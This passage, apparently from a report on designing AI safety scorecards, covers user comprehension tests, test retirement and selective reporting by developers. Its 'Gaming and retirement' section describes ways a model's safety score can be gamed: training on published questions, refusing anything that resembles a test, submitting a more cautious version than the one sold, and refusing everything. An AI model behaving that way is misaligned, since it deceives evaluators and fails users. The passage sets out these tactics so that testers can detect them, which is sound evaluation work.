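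| The dashboard makes clear that one total isn't enough to call an organisation safe | 12 |
| I understand what the score does not represent | 10 |

People who misread a score may still rate their own understanding highly, so a better test would use questions with right answers. Researchers could show one randomly chosen group Heron's total, another its profile and a third both. They would ask whether Heron's biological risk is low (the right answer is that nobody knows), which system a bank should connect to its payments, and how sure people are of their answers. About 90 people per group would be enough to detect a rise from 50% to 70% in correct answers. The group shown both matters most, because people who see the total may not read the profile.

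### Gaming and retirement

Once a score affects sales or permission to release, developers have a reason to improve it in the easiest way available. They could train a model on the published questions, make it refuse anything that resembles a test, or submit a more cautious version than the one they sell. A total score makes this easier because a developer can raise it through whichever component is easiest to change, as Heron's developer could with manipulation.

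To guard against memorisation, testers can publish the method and some sample questions, keep the rest private, and replace them regularly. They can then compare results on old public questions with results on new ones of the same difficulty. If a model behaves safely on 90% of 400 public questions but 75% of 400 new ones, chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap.

Rewording public questions is a weaker check. In the figures from Emmerson and colleagues, rewording lowered the scores of 18 models by an average of only 0.4 points, and no model lost more than 3.1. The models may not have memorised much, or training on a question may also help them answer close paraphrases of it. Testers could check whether they were given a special version of a model by buying ordinary access after release and repeating part of the test unannounced. A test of harmless requests, reported next to the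 refusal score, would expose a model that refuses everything.

Components also wear out, and the rules for retiring them should be in place before anyone knows whom a change would favour. Good reasons to retire one include:

- Nearly every system scores at the top or bottom of its scale.
- The questions have leaked, and results on new questions are clearly different.
- Repeated runs or different graders no longer agree.
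- The harm no longer happens in the way that the test assumes.

A scorecard should still cover a danger after the test for it is retired. If every new model passes a test of hacking skill, the scorecard needs a harder test, and until one exists it should show that all the models exceed what the old test can measure. A safeguard test that every model passes can stay as a routine check outside the score, in case a later update breaks the safeguard.

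When a publisher revises a test, it should run the old and new versions on the same systems for at least one edition, as researchers did with the two versions of SOFA. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a change in the score came from the systems or from the test. The OECD handbook accepts fixed weights for following a trend but says they should change when the aim is to set priorities. A publisher with both aims can issue the revised score along with one calculated under the old rules.

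### When developers report different tests

Developers rarely report the same safety tests, which makes it hard to build a scorecard from published results. In Stanford HAI's tables of seven leading models, developers had published 36 of 63 possible results on capability benchmarks, but only 5 of 63 on safety and responsibility benchmarks. GPT-5.2's only safety or responsibility result was for StrongREJECT, a security test that no other developer in the table reported, so these results can't be used to compare it with the other six models.

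Developers can also inflate a model's score by publishing only its best results. If its results on ten equally relevant tests scatter around its true level with a standard deviation of 10 points, publishing the best three raises its average by about 11 points. Giving more weight to well-documented components doesn't solve this, because it would favour whatever developers choose to publish. The OECD handbook warns that such weights also favour whatever is easy to measure.

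The best remedy is a small common set of tests for each domain, run by the same independent group with the same settings. Developers could add other results in a separate part of the scorecard, where they wouldn't count towards a comparison. Until a common set exists, the table should keep a column for every test and leave the blanks visible, and any ranking should use only the tests that all the ranked systems have taken. Item response theory can compare systems that answered different questions only if the sets of questions overlap and measure the same trait, so it can't make one developer's jailbreak results comparable with another's results on bias.
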